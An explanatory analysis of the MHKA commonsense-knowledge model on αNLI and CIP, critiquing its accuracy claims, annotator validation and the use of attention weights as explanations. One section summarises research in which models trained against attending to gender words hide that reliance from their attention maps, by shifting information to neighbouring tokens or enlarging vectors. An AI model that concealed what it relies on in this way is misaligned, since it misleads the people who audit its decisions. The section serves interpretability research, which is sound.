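Paul and Frank suggest that joint training does badly because RoBERTa wasn't pre-trained on text in COMET's clipped format. That is plausible, since a phrase like "Jordan, is seen as, playful" is odd English. Another possible reason is that the input is much longer and the story comes last, after many irrelevant rules. Paul and Frank also note that the longer input can exceed the memory of a graphics card with 8 to 24 gigabytes. In joint training, all 24 layers of RoBERTa-Large have to process the rules, while in MHKA only the four layers of the knowledge encoder do.

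The separate design is also easier to inspect, because the story attends to the rules in one place, MHKA's reasoning cell. With joint training, rules and story attend to each other in every layer of RoBERTa.

### How much accuracy improves

The table gives Paul and Frank's test results with and without MHKA. The row without pre-training uses a randomly initialized 12-layer transformer instead of RoBERTa.

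| Task | Language model | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with MHKA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | No pre-training | 51.25% | 53.91% | 2.66 |
| αNLI | RoBERTa-Base | 71.13% | 74.17% | 3.04 |
| αNLI | RoBERTa-Large | 84.48% | 87.12% | 2.64 |
| CIP | RoBERTa-Base | 67.98% | 69.70% | 1.72 |
| CIP | RoBERTa-Large | 71.95% | 73.05% | 1.10 |

On αNLI with RoBERTa-Large, the gain is about 81 more correct answers out of 3,059, which removes 17% of the errors and closes 38% of the gap to human accuracy. This was a good result for 2020, but Paul and Frank list a concurrent system, L2R², that scores 86.81% without such rules, within about nine questions of MHKA. L2R² does this by changing the training objective to treat αNLI as a ranking problem.

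Without a pre-trained language model, MHKA can barely do the task even with a full set of rules. Its accuracy of 53.91% is only about 120 correct answers more than guessing would give. Paul and Frank report that the rules add 2.84 points in this case, which is the gain on the development set, the data they used to choose settings. They conclude that the benefit of knowledge is stable and doesn't depend on the power of the language model. The gains are similar in size with and without pre-training, but the reasoning cell still depends heavily on how well RoBERTa represents the story.

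On CIP the gains are smaller, and 1.10 points is only 13 of 1,184 questions. A different set of test questions could shrink that gain considerably. The format of the input has a larger effect. RoBERTa-Base scores 62.8% when the input is the three original sentences followed by the first two of the altered version, and 67.98% when the third sentence is repeated at the end. The repetition adds no new information but raises the score by 5.18 points, three times the gain from the rules.

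RoBERTa-Base also scores 58.9% on CIP, compared with 50% for guessing, when it isn't given the third sentence, the one whose truth it has to judge. The original and altered second sentences must therefore contain some clue to the label. Perhaps workers usually rewrote what followed a drastic alteration but not a mild one. A model could exploit that pattern without working out whether Bob would still call his neighbour.

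### Less data, fewer heads, fewer layers

Paul and Frank also trained on 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of αNLI's 169,654 training examples, where 1% is about 1,700. MHKA outperformed plain RoBERTa at every size, for both Base and Large. This fits the idea that rules supply knowledge that a model would otherwise have to learn from examples. But MHKA draws on far more data than these subsets, because it uses what COMET learned from hundreds of thousands of ATOMIC's rules.

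Paul and Frank also varied the size of the reasoning cell. They tried one, two and four heads (three doesn't divide evenly into 1,024) and different numbers of layers, and accuracy rose with both. They explain that several heads let the model focus on several rules at once, and several layers let it select rules repeatedly.

The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment only measures accuracy. A single head can also spread its weight over several rules. Extra heads let the model blend the rules in several proportions at once, but showing that they do so would require checking whether the heads attend to different rules. Adding layers also makes the model larger, which might help for reasons unrelated to selecting rules. Adding heads normally doesn't make the model larger, since it divides the same vectors into smaller parts.

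### Training on CIP first

Learning which events would change an outcome might also help a model find the event that explains one. Paul and Frank tested this by training a model on CIP and then on 5% of the αNLI data, about 8,500 examples, so that the two training sets were similar in size.

RoBERTa-Large trained only on the αNLI examples scored 76.8% on the αNLI test set. Training on CIP first raised this to 79.04%, and using MHKA as well raised it to 80.77%. The steps are 2.24 and 1.73 points, which add up to 3.97. (Paul and Frank's text gives the first step as 2.84, but that doesn't agree with their table or with their own total.)

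They take this as confirmation that counterfactual reasoning supports abductive reasoning. The improvement is clear, but counterfactual reasoning may not be its cause. The model that trained on CIP first had trained on 12,700 more examples, and both datasets come from ROCStories, so extra training on these short stories could have helped whatever the task was. One could test this by training a model on the same CIP stories with a different task, such as putting the sentences in order, before training it on αNLI. If that helped as much, counterfactual reasoning would not be the reason for the improvement.

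### What a gain cannot show

Paul and Frank attribute the improvement on αNLI mainly to the knowledge and the attention technique. But MHKA adds eight layers to RoBERTa as well as the rules. If those layers have standard proportions, they add roughly 100 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to the 355 million in RoBERTa-Large. Extra parameters can improve accuracy even without the rules.

Separating the two effects takes four results, and the paper has three of them:

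| αNLI test accuracy, RoBERTa-Large | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra layers | 84.48% | 84.91% |
| With the extra layers | no result | 87.12% |

Paul and Frank don't report training a model that has the extra layers but blank or random rules. If such a model scored about 84.5%, the improvement would be due to the rules, but if it scored about 87%, none of it would be. They did remove and alter rules in a model already trained with them, but such a model may do worse without the rules simply because its input has become unfamiliar.

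There is some evidence that the new layers alone don't explain MHKA's advantage over RoBERTa. Large new layers are usually hard to train on 1,700 examples, but MHKA still outperformed RoBERTa with that few. A control with blank rules would provide much better evidence and require only one more set of training runs. Training on rules from a different story would be even more informative, because it would keep the layers and COMET's style of phrasing and remove only the connection between the rules and the story.

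Even if the rules accounted for the whole gain, this wouldn't show that the model reasons with them, because they also help a model that only matches sentiment words. For example, "happy" in a rule about the phone call matches "felt much better" more obviously than "called some close friends to chat" does.

### αNLI since 2020

In 2020, 87% was among the best results on αNLI, and MHKA needed nearly 170,000 training examples to reach it. General-purpose language models now reach similar scores without training for the task. In *Abductive Computational Systems*, Sood, Grace and colleagues (2025) gave the test questions to the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, which answered 86.2% correctly. They call the result only indicative because the model's training data may have included test questions. The same concern applies to any recent model, because αNLI has been public since 2019.

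*Wiring the 'Why'* reports only 83.6% for Llama 3.1 70B, using its own prompt. The two figures differ by 2.6 points, about as much as MHKA gained from its rules and extra layers together. A small difference between scores from separate papers therefore means very little, and the survey warns against such comparisons. It also reports the same score, 87.2%, for GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4, so αNLI no longer seems to separate strong models.

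In the most recent results, Salimi and colleagues compare direct answers with answers given after written reasoning. Writing out the reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Luna's score from 88.0% to 93.3%, but changed the scores of Gemini-3.8-Flash and Gemma-4-31B by less than a point. The test has only 50 questions, so each is worth two points. The smaller changes therefore mean little, and the scores above the human figure aren't firm either.

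Smaller models benefit more from writing out their reasoning. Gemma-4-E4B went from 82.0% to 88.0%, level with MHKA. Gemma has no list of rules from COMET, so any everyday knowledge it uses comes from its own training. Salimi and colleagues caution that written reasoning is a model's output and not a record of its internal computation, so it cannot simply replace attention weights as an explanation.

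Writing an explanation looks much harder than choosing one. All the systems that Salimi and colleagues tested averaged 84.5% accuracy on these stories when choosing between hypotheses and 38.2% when writing their own. Part of that drop probably comes from the scoring, because a judge model compared each answer with a single reference explanation, and a story can have several good explanations. *Wiring the 'Why'* compared explanations in pairs to see which was better, and GPT-5.4's explanation beat the human-written one 71.3% of the time.

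The original task, choosing between two hypotheses, leaves little room for improvement. If someone gave COMET's rules to one of these models today, a real gain of two or three points would be hard to detect on a sample of 50 questions because it would amount to one more correct answer.

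## Which rules does the model point to, and do people agree?

Rules that add little accuracy to a strong model could still be useful if they show a reader which knowledge the model used to reach an answer. The reader needs a score for each rule, but MHKA's attention weights belong to single tokens, so thousands of them must be combined to rank the rules. Paul and Frank report such scores, add a second measure of their own, and compare both with people's judgments of which rules are relevant.

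### From token weights to rule scores

The ranking of Dotty's rules depends on which story tokens we look at, how we combine the attention weights on each rule's tokens, and which heads and layers we include. Changing only how we combine the weights can change the ranking. The table compares two invented rules, which together receive 0.70 of the attention.

| Invented rule | Tokens | Weight on each token | Sum | Mean |
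|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer rule | 8 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Shorter rule | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The longer rule ranks higher when attention is summed over each rule's tokens, and the shorter one ranks higher when it is averaged. The sum is better for measuring how much of the blended vector came from each rule, because the blend is itself a sum over tokens. The mean removes the sum's advantage for longer rules, but it dilutes one important word among several unimportant ones.

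Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) faced the same problem in *What Does BERT Look At?* with words that BERT splits into several tokens. They summed the attention going to such a word and averaged the attention coming from it, so that each word's weights still add up to 1. They also found that over half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 goes to separator tokens, which only mark where a passage ends, compared with about 1/64 if attention were split evenly. Some of the deeper heads favour full stops and commas instead. If MHKA's heads behave similarly, a rule's score may partly measure attention to its commas.

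Researchers can test ways of combining attention weights when they already know which items are relevant. *AttnLink* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's attention to rank the columns of a database by how much a question needs them. The correct database query shows which columns are needed. Average precision is 100% when every needed column ranks above all the others. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, averaging the attention weights over a column name's tokens gave 79.8%, summing them gave 79.5%, and using only the first token gave 78.1%. The choice of attention head mattered more, as only a few heads ranked the columns well. Averaging over several heads or layers brought no consistent gain, so *AttnLink* uses a single head.

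The prompt had the largest effect. The head scored 79.8% when the prompt told the model to copy out one relevant column name, but the same head scored 25.6% on the same questions when the prompt told the model to identify and briefly explain all the relevant columns. A head that ranks items well in one setting can therefore rank them very poorly in another.

*AnchorCredit* (2026) uses attention to match sentences of written reasoning with the components of a structured answer, and checks the matches against labels from GPT-5.6 Terra. Averaging over all eight usable layers worked best, agreeing with the labels for 94.3% of 7,807 sentences. Early layers alone reached 93.1%, middle layers 91.0% and late layers 84.0%. For the database columns, by contrast, a single head was enough. Nobody can tell in advance which choice suits MHKA.

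Paul and Frank print "normalized attention scores" for rules without explaining how they combined attention across tokens, heads and layers. The instructions they published with their code cover installation but not this step. They had annotated rules that they could have used to test different ways of doing this, but they report no such test.

For Dotty's question, the paper groups the weights by relation type instead of by rule. It reports that the model "correctly attended" to what Dotty wanted beforehand, what she needed, what she wants next, and the effect on others. COMET generates a rule of each type for every sentence, so a high weight on "wants" doesn't show which sentence's rule received it. The list also leaves out how Dotty feels, the relation type of "Dotty calls friends, so Dotty feels happy". A person would probably put that type first in a question about her mood.

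### The similarity score

Paul and Frank's second measure is the dot product between the reasoning cell's final representation and each rule. A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results, so vectors that point in similar directions tend to score high. Paul and Frank reason that if the cell has incorporated a rule, its output should resemble that rule more than it resembles irrelevant ones.

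The similarity score differs from attention in three ways. The model uses attention weights to compute its answer, while an observer computes the similarity score afterwards. Attention weights add up to 1, so one rule can gain weight only if others lose it, but all the similarity scores can be high at once. Attention describes what was blended, while similarity describes the final result, including anything that was present from the start.

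A diagram of MHKA in Paul's dissertation shows an "Add & Layer Norm" step after the attention, which indicates that the reasoning cell does have a residual path. A simplified cell with one layer and two rules shows why this matters:

output = story + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

output · r₁ = story · r₁ + w₁(r₁ · r₁) + w₂(r₂ · r₁).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rules' vectors, and w₁ and w₂ are their attention weights. In the second equation, only the middle term measures how much of rule 1 the cell added. The first term measures how much the rule already resembled the story, and the last term is larger when the two rules are more similar.

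Suppose the story's vector is (3, 0), rule 1 is (2, 0) with a weight of 0.1, and rule 2 is (0, 2) with a weight of 0.9. The output is (3.2, 1.8). Rule 1 has a similarity to the output of 6.4, compared with 3.6 for rule 2, even though rule 2 received nine times as much attention.

A rule that repeats the story's words could therefore score high even if the reasoning cell did not use it. Annotators may well call such a rule relevant too, so their grades could agree with the similarity scores even if the cell did nothing. One could check this by comparing the rules with the story's vectors before those vectors enter the cell. If these similarities matched the annotators' grades equally well, the agreement would not be evidence of what the cell does.

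### What the annotators found

For the manual validation, Paul and Frank randomly sampled 100 questions from the αNLI development set that RoBERTa-Large had answered wrongly. MHKA answered 56 of them correctly. Two annotators graded the rules as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant. The table also includes the shares for those 56 questions, from Paul's dissertation.

| Grade | All 100 questions | The 56 that MHKA answered correctly |
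|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 20.5% | 45.4% |
| Partly relevant | 47.3% | 35.3% |
| Irrelevant | 32.2% | 19.3% |

Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.62. Its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two people who assigned the three grades at random in the proportions above would agree 37% of the time, so a κ of 0.62 corresponds to about 76% observed agreement. This is respectable for a judgment as loose as relevance, but the annotators still disagreed on about one grade in four.

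The validation measures the quality of COMET's rules, regardless of how MHKA uses them, and the result depends heavily on how the middle grade, "partly relevant", is treated. Counting partly relevant rules as relevant gives 67.8%, and leaving them out gives 20.5%. Paul and Frank don't define the grade. In a similar study of the 2019 model's chains of facts, Paul describes 42% of the chains as partially relevant. That figure includes 18% that were scored as irrelevant chains whose two end points suited the story.

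All 100 questions come from the roughly 15% that RoBERTa-Large gets wrong, and COMET's rules may be better or worse for the rest. Paul and Frank selected the questions along with their correct answers, and if the annotators saw those answers, they may have graded some rules higher as a result. For example, a rule about people getting splashed looks more relevant to someone who already knows that Jordan's dog jumped into the pool.

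It is plausible that MHKA answers better when it has better rules, as the second column of the table seems to show, but the figures are poor evidence for this because the two columns are hard to reconcile. If every question had about the same number of rules, the relevant rules for the 56 questions alone would make up 25% of all the rules (45.4% of 56%), more than the 20.5% reported for all 100 questions. The figures are compatible only if the 56 questions had at most 45% of the rules, and at that limit none of the other 44 questions would have had a relevant rule.

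Paul compares the 20% with about 35% for his later model COINS, which generates rules using the story as context. He suggests that the knowledge sources may be incomplete, the extraction methods may need improvement, or the rules should account for context better. The two percentages are only loosely comparable, because three annotators judged COINS on 50 examples by a different definition of relevance. Still, the difference fits the earlier evidence that COMET's main weakness is generating rules for one sentence at a time.

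### The rules that people would have written

Besides grading, the annotators wrote down the rules they thought a model would need to answer the same 100 questions, using ATOMIC's relation types. Paul and Frank report that 90 questions required such rules, with about three important rules each. The other 10 presumably required knowledge that doesn't fit ATOMIC's format.

Paul and Frank take this as a sign that models need to find a chain of rules. The count alone doesn't establish that, because three rules can support an answer separately. For Dotty, one rule might be that friends cheer people up and another that bad food makes people sick. Each supports the phone call as the answer, but neither leads to the other. Daniel's lemonade stand is a better example of a chain, because money links the three sentences.

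Six relation types mattered most: what the person intended, needed, wanted next and felt, and the effects on that person and on others. In tests of COMET's first version, its rules about feelings were much more reliable than its rules about what happens to a person.

The written rules make it possible to count how many of the three or so needed rules COMET generated for each question, and to check how highly MHKA ranked them. Paul and Frank don't report either result. Grading can't replace these checks, because a list may contain many relevant rules and still lack the one that settles the question.

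### Larry's weight

The main case study concerns Larry, who went to get some fast food and later decided to stop eating it. One hypothesis is that he ended up getting a shower and smelling bad. The correct one is that he gained 20 pounds in one month. Paul and Frank show the annotators' grades next to the attention and similarity scores, and point out two rules that do well on all three:

- He gained 20 pounds in one month because he wanted to lose weight.
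- He would stop eating fast food, so he wants to lose weight.

The rule about fast food is sensible, but the one about the 20 pounds is backwards. Its relation type, xIntent, gives the reason for an action, so the rule means that Larry gained weight because he wanted to lose it. The reverse would fit the story: someone who has gained weight will then want to lose it. The annotators still graded the xIntent rule as relevant, probably because they read it charitably or looked mainly at the phrase "lose weight".

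The model may have done something similar. Both rules contain that phrase, which connects the correct hypothesis with Larry's decision, so a system that only matched words would also favour them. The rules' resemblance to each other also raises their similarity scores, because any weight on one makes the output more similar to the other. The model and the annotators picked out the same rules, but one of those rules is false as written, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model used the rules' meaning.

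Paul and Frank give no rule for choosing Larry's question. They analyse two examples with attention weights, Larry's and Dotty's, and describe both as successes. Paul's dissertation does include a failure from the 2019 model. Tom takes the scenic way home, and the annotated need is serenity. The ranking program had found a relevant chain of facts, but the model put its largest displayed weight, 0.083, on a chain from "home" to "family". Two chains involving "calm" each received less than 0.001. The model still included serenity among the four needs it predicted.

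### Seven out of ten

Paul and Frank randomly selected 10 questions from the development set. For 7 of them, MHKA gave higher similarity scores to relevant or partly relevant rules than to irrelevant ones.

Ten questions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 10 runs from about 35% to 93%, while for 70 out of 100 it would run from about 60% to 79%. Paul and Frank already had 100 annotated questions, so a larger check would have required little more annotation.

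They also don't report how often the result would occur by chance, which depends on what "higher" means. The table gives three possible readings. For the middle one, it assumes that 67.8% of the rules are at least partly relevant, as in the validation.

| What counts as a success | Expected successes by chance, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The relevant and partly relevant rules have a higher average score than the irrelevant ones | About 5 |
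| The rule with the highest score is relevant or partly relevant | About 7 |
| Every relevant or partly relevant rule scores above every irrelevant one | Almost 0 |

Paul and Frank don't specify which comparison they made, so 7 successes out of 10 could mean almost anything from no agreement to excellent agreement. If they compared averages, 7 or more successes would occur by chance about 17% of the time. If they looked only at the top rule, random scores would produce 7. If they required perfect separation, 7 would be remarkable.

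The count also concerns similarity, and Paul and Frank give no corresponding figure for attention weights, which they say they don't regard as explanations. The case of Larry is therefore the best evidence that MHKA's attention agrees with people.

A better check would be to rank all the rules for each annotated question by attention and calculate average precision, as Song and colleagues do for database columns. It should include two simple baselines, one ranking the rules by length and the other by the number of words they share with the story. If attention did no better than word overlap, even high agreement with people would be unimpressive.

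### Whose common sense?

The results of even a large check would depend on who judged the rules. The two annotators agreed fairly well (κ = 0.62), but other people might have graded the rules differently. Paul and Frank don't describe the annotators.

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) examine how much people differ, using ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people recruited online. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Only 12 of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it.

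A statement's score combines consensus (how one-sided the vote was) with awareness (how well people predicted the majority). For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 of the 22 expected others to agree. Consensus is therefore 73% (an even split counts as 0%), awareness is 95%, and the combined score is 83%.

When Nguyen and colleagues randomly split the raters into two halves and scored every statement separately in each, the scores correlated at only 0.60. Part of the shortfall is noise, because each statement has about 23 raters, which leaves only 11 or 12 in each half. Groups that small would differ somewhat even if they came from a population with stable views, and scores from just two annotators would be noisier still.

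People also agreed less about social statements than about physical ones, which is a concern for MHKA because its rules are mostly about motives and feelings. The gap may be smaller for COMET's rules, because the social statements include aphorisms such as "Justice without force is powerless", which are easier to dispute than the claim that someone who calls her friends feels happy. The raters judged whether statements were true, while Paul and Frank's annotators judged whether rules were relevant to a story. People can agree that friends cheer people up and still disagree about whether that explains Dotty's evening.

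Paul discusses this kind of disagreement in his dissertation, using a story from the COINS study. Ken is driving home in the snow, and at the end his car loses traction and hits a tree. One person filled the gap by writing that he drove slowly to avoid accidents but the roads were too slick. Another wrote that he was going very fast. Both versions make sense, but they call for different rules. αNLI leaves less room for such differences because it fixes the two hypotheses in advance, though people may still disagree about which rules support the better one.

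More annotators would help, especially if researchers reported the spread of their grades instead of a single majority label. Using a language model to grade the rules would be cheaper, and *AnchorCredit* takes its reference labels from one, but a model's grades might not represent people's views. Nguyen and colleagues used the answer probabilities of 35 language models to simulate populations of raters. The closest match correlated with the human scores at 0.43, and GPT-4o at 0.13. The two halves of the human sample correlated with each other at 0.60.

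## Does a high attention weight mean the model relied on the rule?

Paul and Frank print attention scores for Larry's rules but say in a footnote that they don't consider attention maps to be explanations. They assume only that attention gives an intuitive view of the model's inner workings. Elsewhere they claim more, that the model allows inspection "by analyzing the used knowledge". The weights alone can't show whether the model relied on a rule, because that depends on what the output would have been without that rule.

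The footnote appeared a year after several groups of researchers began arguing about whether attention explains a model's output. They ran most of their experiments on recurrent classifiers, older models that read a text word by word and sort it into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. MHKA has a different design, so some of their objections apply to it more strongly than others.

### Attention and other measures of importance

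In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these models use a recurrent network called a BiLSTM, which processes the text in both directions, so each word's vector can contain information from the whole text. One attention layer then takes a weighted average of the word vectors, and a final layer uses that average to produce an answer.

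Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the answer, they should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters. One such measure is leave-one-out: delete a word, run the model again and record how much the output changes. Another is the gradient, which is how quickly the output would change if the word's representation changed slightly. To compare the rankings that these measures give, they used Kendall's τ:

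τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means the two rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

The table shows the average τ between attention and each measure, with a range where the result differs between classes. The middle column comes from a simpler model that encodes each word without its neighbours.

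| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, words encoded separately | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |
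| Questions that need two supporting facts (bAbI 2) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The agreement is much better when the model encodes words separately, because the weight on "waste" then applies to that word alone rather than to a BiLSTM vector that may describe much of the review.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither the gradient nor leave-one-out is a perfect standard, and that a long text contains many unimportant words whose ranking is mostly noise. But noise should lower every correlation, and they found that the gradient and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. The one exception was SNLI, where leave-one-out agreed with attention about as well as with the gradient. SNLI is the closest of these tasks to MHKA's, because the model uses one sentence to attend over another, much as MHKA uses a story to attend over rules.

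*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a later objection to judging attention by comparing it with other measures of importance. Neely and colleagues found in 2021 that many of these measures agree poorly with one another. Disagreement with one of them is therefore weak evidence against attention, unless there is a separate reason to trust that measure.

There is reason to compare attention weights with leave-one-out results for rules, because leave-one-out is close to the definition of reliance. One could delete the 23 rules for one of Jordan's hypotheses one at a time, record how much the hypothesis's score changes, and compare those changes with the attention weights. This takes 23 extra runs and gives 253 pairs of rules to compare. Paul and Frank don't report such a comparison.

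### Changing the weights by hand

Jain and Wallace also expected that if the weights explain an answer, changing them should change the answer. They left the word vectors as they were, shuffled the weights among them 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. For one negative film review, the model put much of its attention on the word "waste" and gave a 1% probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed that probability by only 0.6 percentage points.

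They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the output almost the same, within 0.01 for classification. For the film review, they found a set that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and still gave 1%. They found very different weights like this for many of the texts. Diabetes was a partial exception, because when the model had classified a patient as diabetic, changing the weights usually changed the output. This is probably because a few words in the record are enough to identify the condition.

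The film review is a less striking example than it seems. The model turns an internal score into a probability with a function that is nearly flat at the extremes. A score of −4.6 gives about 1% and −4 gives 1.8%, so a noticeable change in the score barely changes the probability. If this test is repeated on MHKA, comparing the two hypotheses' scores before converting them into probabilities would show such changes more clearly.

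Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items instead of shuffling them. They set the highest weight to zero, scaled up the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen item. In their main models, which attend over the sentences of a document, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of cases. When only one removal changed it, that was usually the removal of the highest-weighted item.

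The highest weight tends to matter more than a random one, but often neither is necessary for the prediction. Serrano and Smith point out that the evidence may be spread over a document. For example, a question about sport could mention the sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it.

They therefore also removed items one at a time, from most to least important under a given ranking, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention usually did better than a random order. But for every model that encoded words in context, cases where the gradient needed fewer removals than attention outnumbered the opposite cases by at least 1.6 to 1. When the model encoded words separately, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

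The same procedure would work on Dotty's rules, but removing one rule also increases the influence of the others. Suppose the weights are 0.67 for the friendship rule, 0.24 for a rule about wanting to talk, and 0.09 for a rule about others feeling tired. Removing the friendship rule and rescaling the rest roughly triples the other two weights, to 0.73 and 0.27. If the rule about wanting to talk also favours the phone call, the answer may well stay the same, even though the friendship rule contributed most of the support in the original run.

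### The reply: "Attention is not not Explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the comparison with other measures but object to the weights that Jain and Wallace constructed, because the model never produced them. The model's attention layer learned together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace disconnected the two and looked for new weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, which the model reduces to a single number, so we should expect many sets of weights to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide *an* explanation even if it isn't the only one.

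As a simpler check, Wiegreffe and Pinter propose first training the same model with equal attention weights on every word to see whether it performs worse. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On the diabetes data, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706. On two sets of news texts the drop was less than 0.01, and they left these out of their later experiments, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The drop on SST was also only 0.009, but they kept it as a borderline case.

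They next tested whether the learned weights contain useful information about the words. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and supplied the weights from outside. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Weights supplied to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learns itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
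| Weights from the trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from a BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the BiLSTM's weights aren't arbitrary and tend to pick out words that matter for the task. It is weaker evidence about why the BiLSTM gave a particular answer, because a word can be informative even if the BiLSTM didn't rely on it.

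The last row comes from the most important part of the reply. Instead of choosing new weights for each text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the predictions of the first while attending to different words. It minimised

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention,

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on attending differently. This was harder than changing weights one text at a time, but it worked. On all four tasks they found a second model with nearly the same F1 and very different attention. Its weights were usually poor guides for the simple network, with anemia as the exception.

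Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention may be a plausible explanation of how a model links inputs to outputs, but shouldn't be treated as the only true one. Their result doesn't show whether attention is faithful, because two models can reach the same predictions in different ways. The second BiLSTM may have moved information from the important words into the vectors of other words before attending to them. Its weights could then be accurate about which vectors it used but misleading about which words mattered.

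Both their checks would be easy to adapt to MHKA. One could train it with equal weights on all the rules. If it still scored about 87%, the learned weights would add little to its accuracy, and there would be little reason to interpret them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight copies of their model from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. Paul and Frank already had five such copies of MHKA, so they could have checked whether all five give the most weight to the same rules for Larry.

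### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, show that attention can mislead people in practice. They chose words that a model needed for its task, such as words that indicate gender, and penalised the model during training for attending to them. Most of the models, including versions of BERT, learned to give these words almost no weight while staying about as accurate as before, which they couldn't have done without using the words.

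In a study with three participants, people thought gender had influenced most of the predictions when they saw the original attention weights, but none when they saw the manipulated weights. They found the manipulated weights nearly as trustworthy as the originals.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the models did this. Some passed the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. Models that couldn't do that made the vectors of the penalised words larger, which compensated for the words' small attention weights.

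This result doesn't show that MHKA's weights are misleading, because nobody trained MHKA to hide anything. But MHKA's training doesn't make the weights informative either, since it rewards only correct answers. Both mechanisms that Pruthi and colleagues found could also occur in a transformer.

### The size of what gets blended

A weight determines how much of a vector enters the blend, but vectors differ in size. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head as

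output = Σ αᵢ f(xᵢ),

where αᵢ is the weight on item i and f(xᵢ) is its value vector after the head has transformed it. They measure the item's contribution by the length of αᵢ f(xᵢ), so both factors count. An invented example with two rules shows how this can reverse a ranking.

| Invented rule | Attention weight | Length of its vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dotty calls friends, so others want to have fun | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
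| Dotty calls friends, so Dotty feels happy | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The rule about fun has more than twice the weight, but the friendship rule contributes over four times as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues similarly found that the separator tokens in BERT get much of the attention but contribute little, because their vectors are short. The heads that give separators more weight also tend to give them shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. This supports an earlier suggestion by Clark and colleagues that a head attends to separators when it has nothing useful to add. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't give every token a weight of zero, but it can put the weight on separators, where it has little effect.

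Commas and full stops show the same pattern more weakly, at −0.25. The commas in COMET's rules could therefore raise a rule's total weight while adding almost nothing to the story.

For ordinary words the correction is smaller. In BERT, the length of a vector typically varies by about 22% around its average and barely correlates with weight (−0.06). Common words tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones, which could reduce the contribution of phrases like "to have fun". In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues found that contributions matched German words to their translations more accurately than weights did.

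Contribution is therefore a better measure than weight, and anyone with MHKA's code could calculate it. But it still doesn't measure reliance, because two large contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, and the classifier may ignore the direction of a large contribution.

### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace found alternative weights by searching for them. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that such alternatives must exist for long inputs. The simplest case has three rules, each with a single number as its value.

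| | Rule with value 3 | Rule with value 2 | Rule with value 1 | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of weights | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Second set of weights | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The two sets would give a reader very different impressions of which rule mattered, but the rest of the model receives the same number in both cases.

Real value vectors have many entries, so it takes more items before this has to happen. Let A be the matrix of attention weights and T the matrix of transformed value vectors, with one row per token. The output is AT. If there is a nonzero matrix Ã for which ÃT = 0, then

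(A + Ã)T = AT + ÃT = AT,

and the new weights A + Ã give exactly the same output. Such a matrix exists whenever T has more rows than a head has dimensions, because some rows must then be combinations of others. The new weights also have to be positive and add up to 1. Brunner and colleagues show that this is generally possible once the number of tokens exceeds the number of dimensions by at least two.

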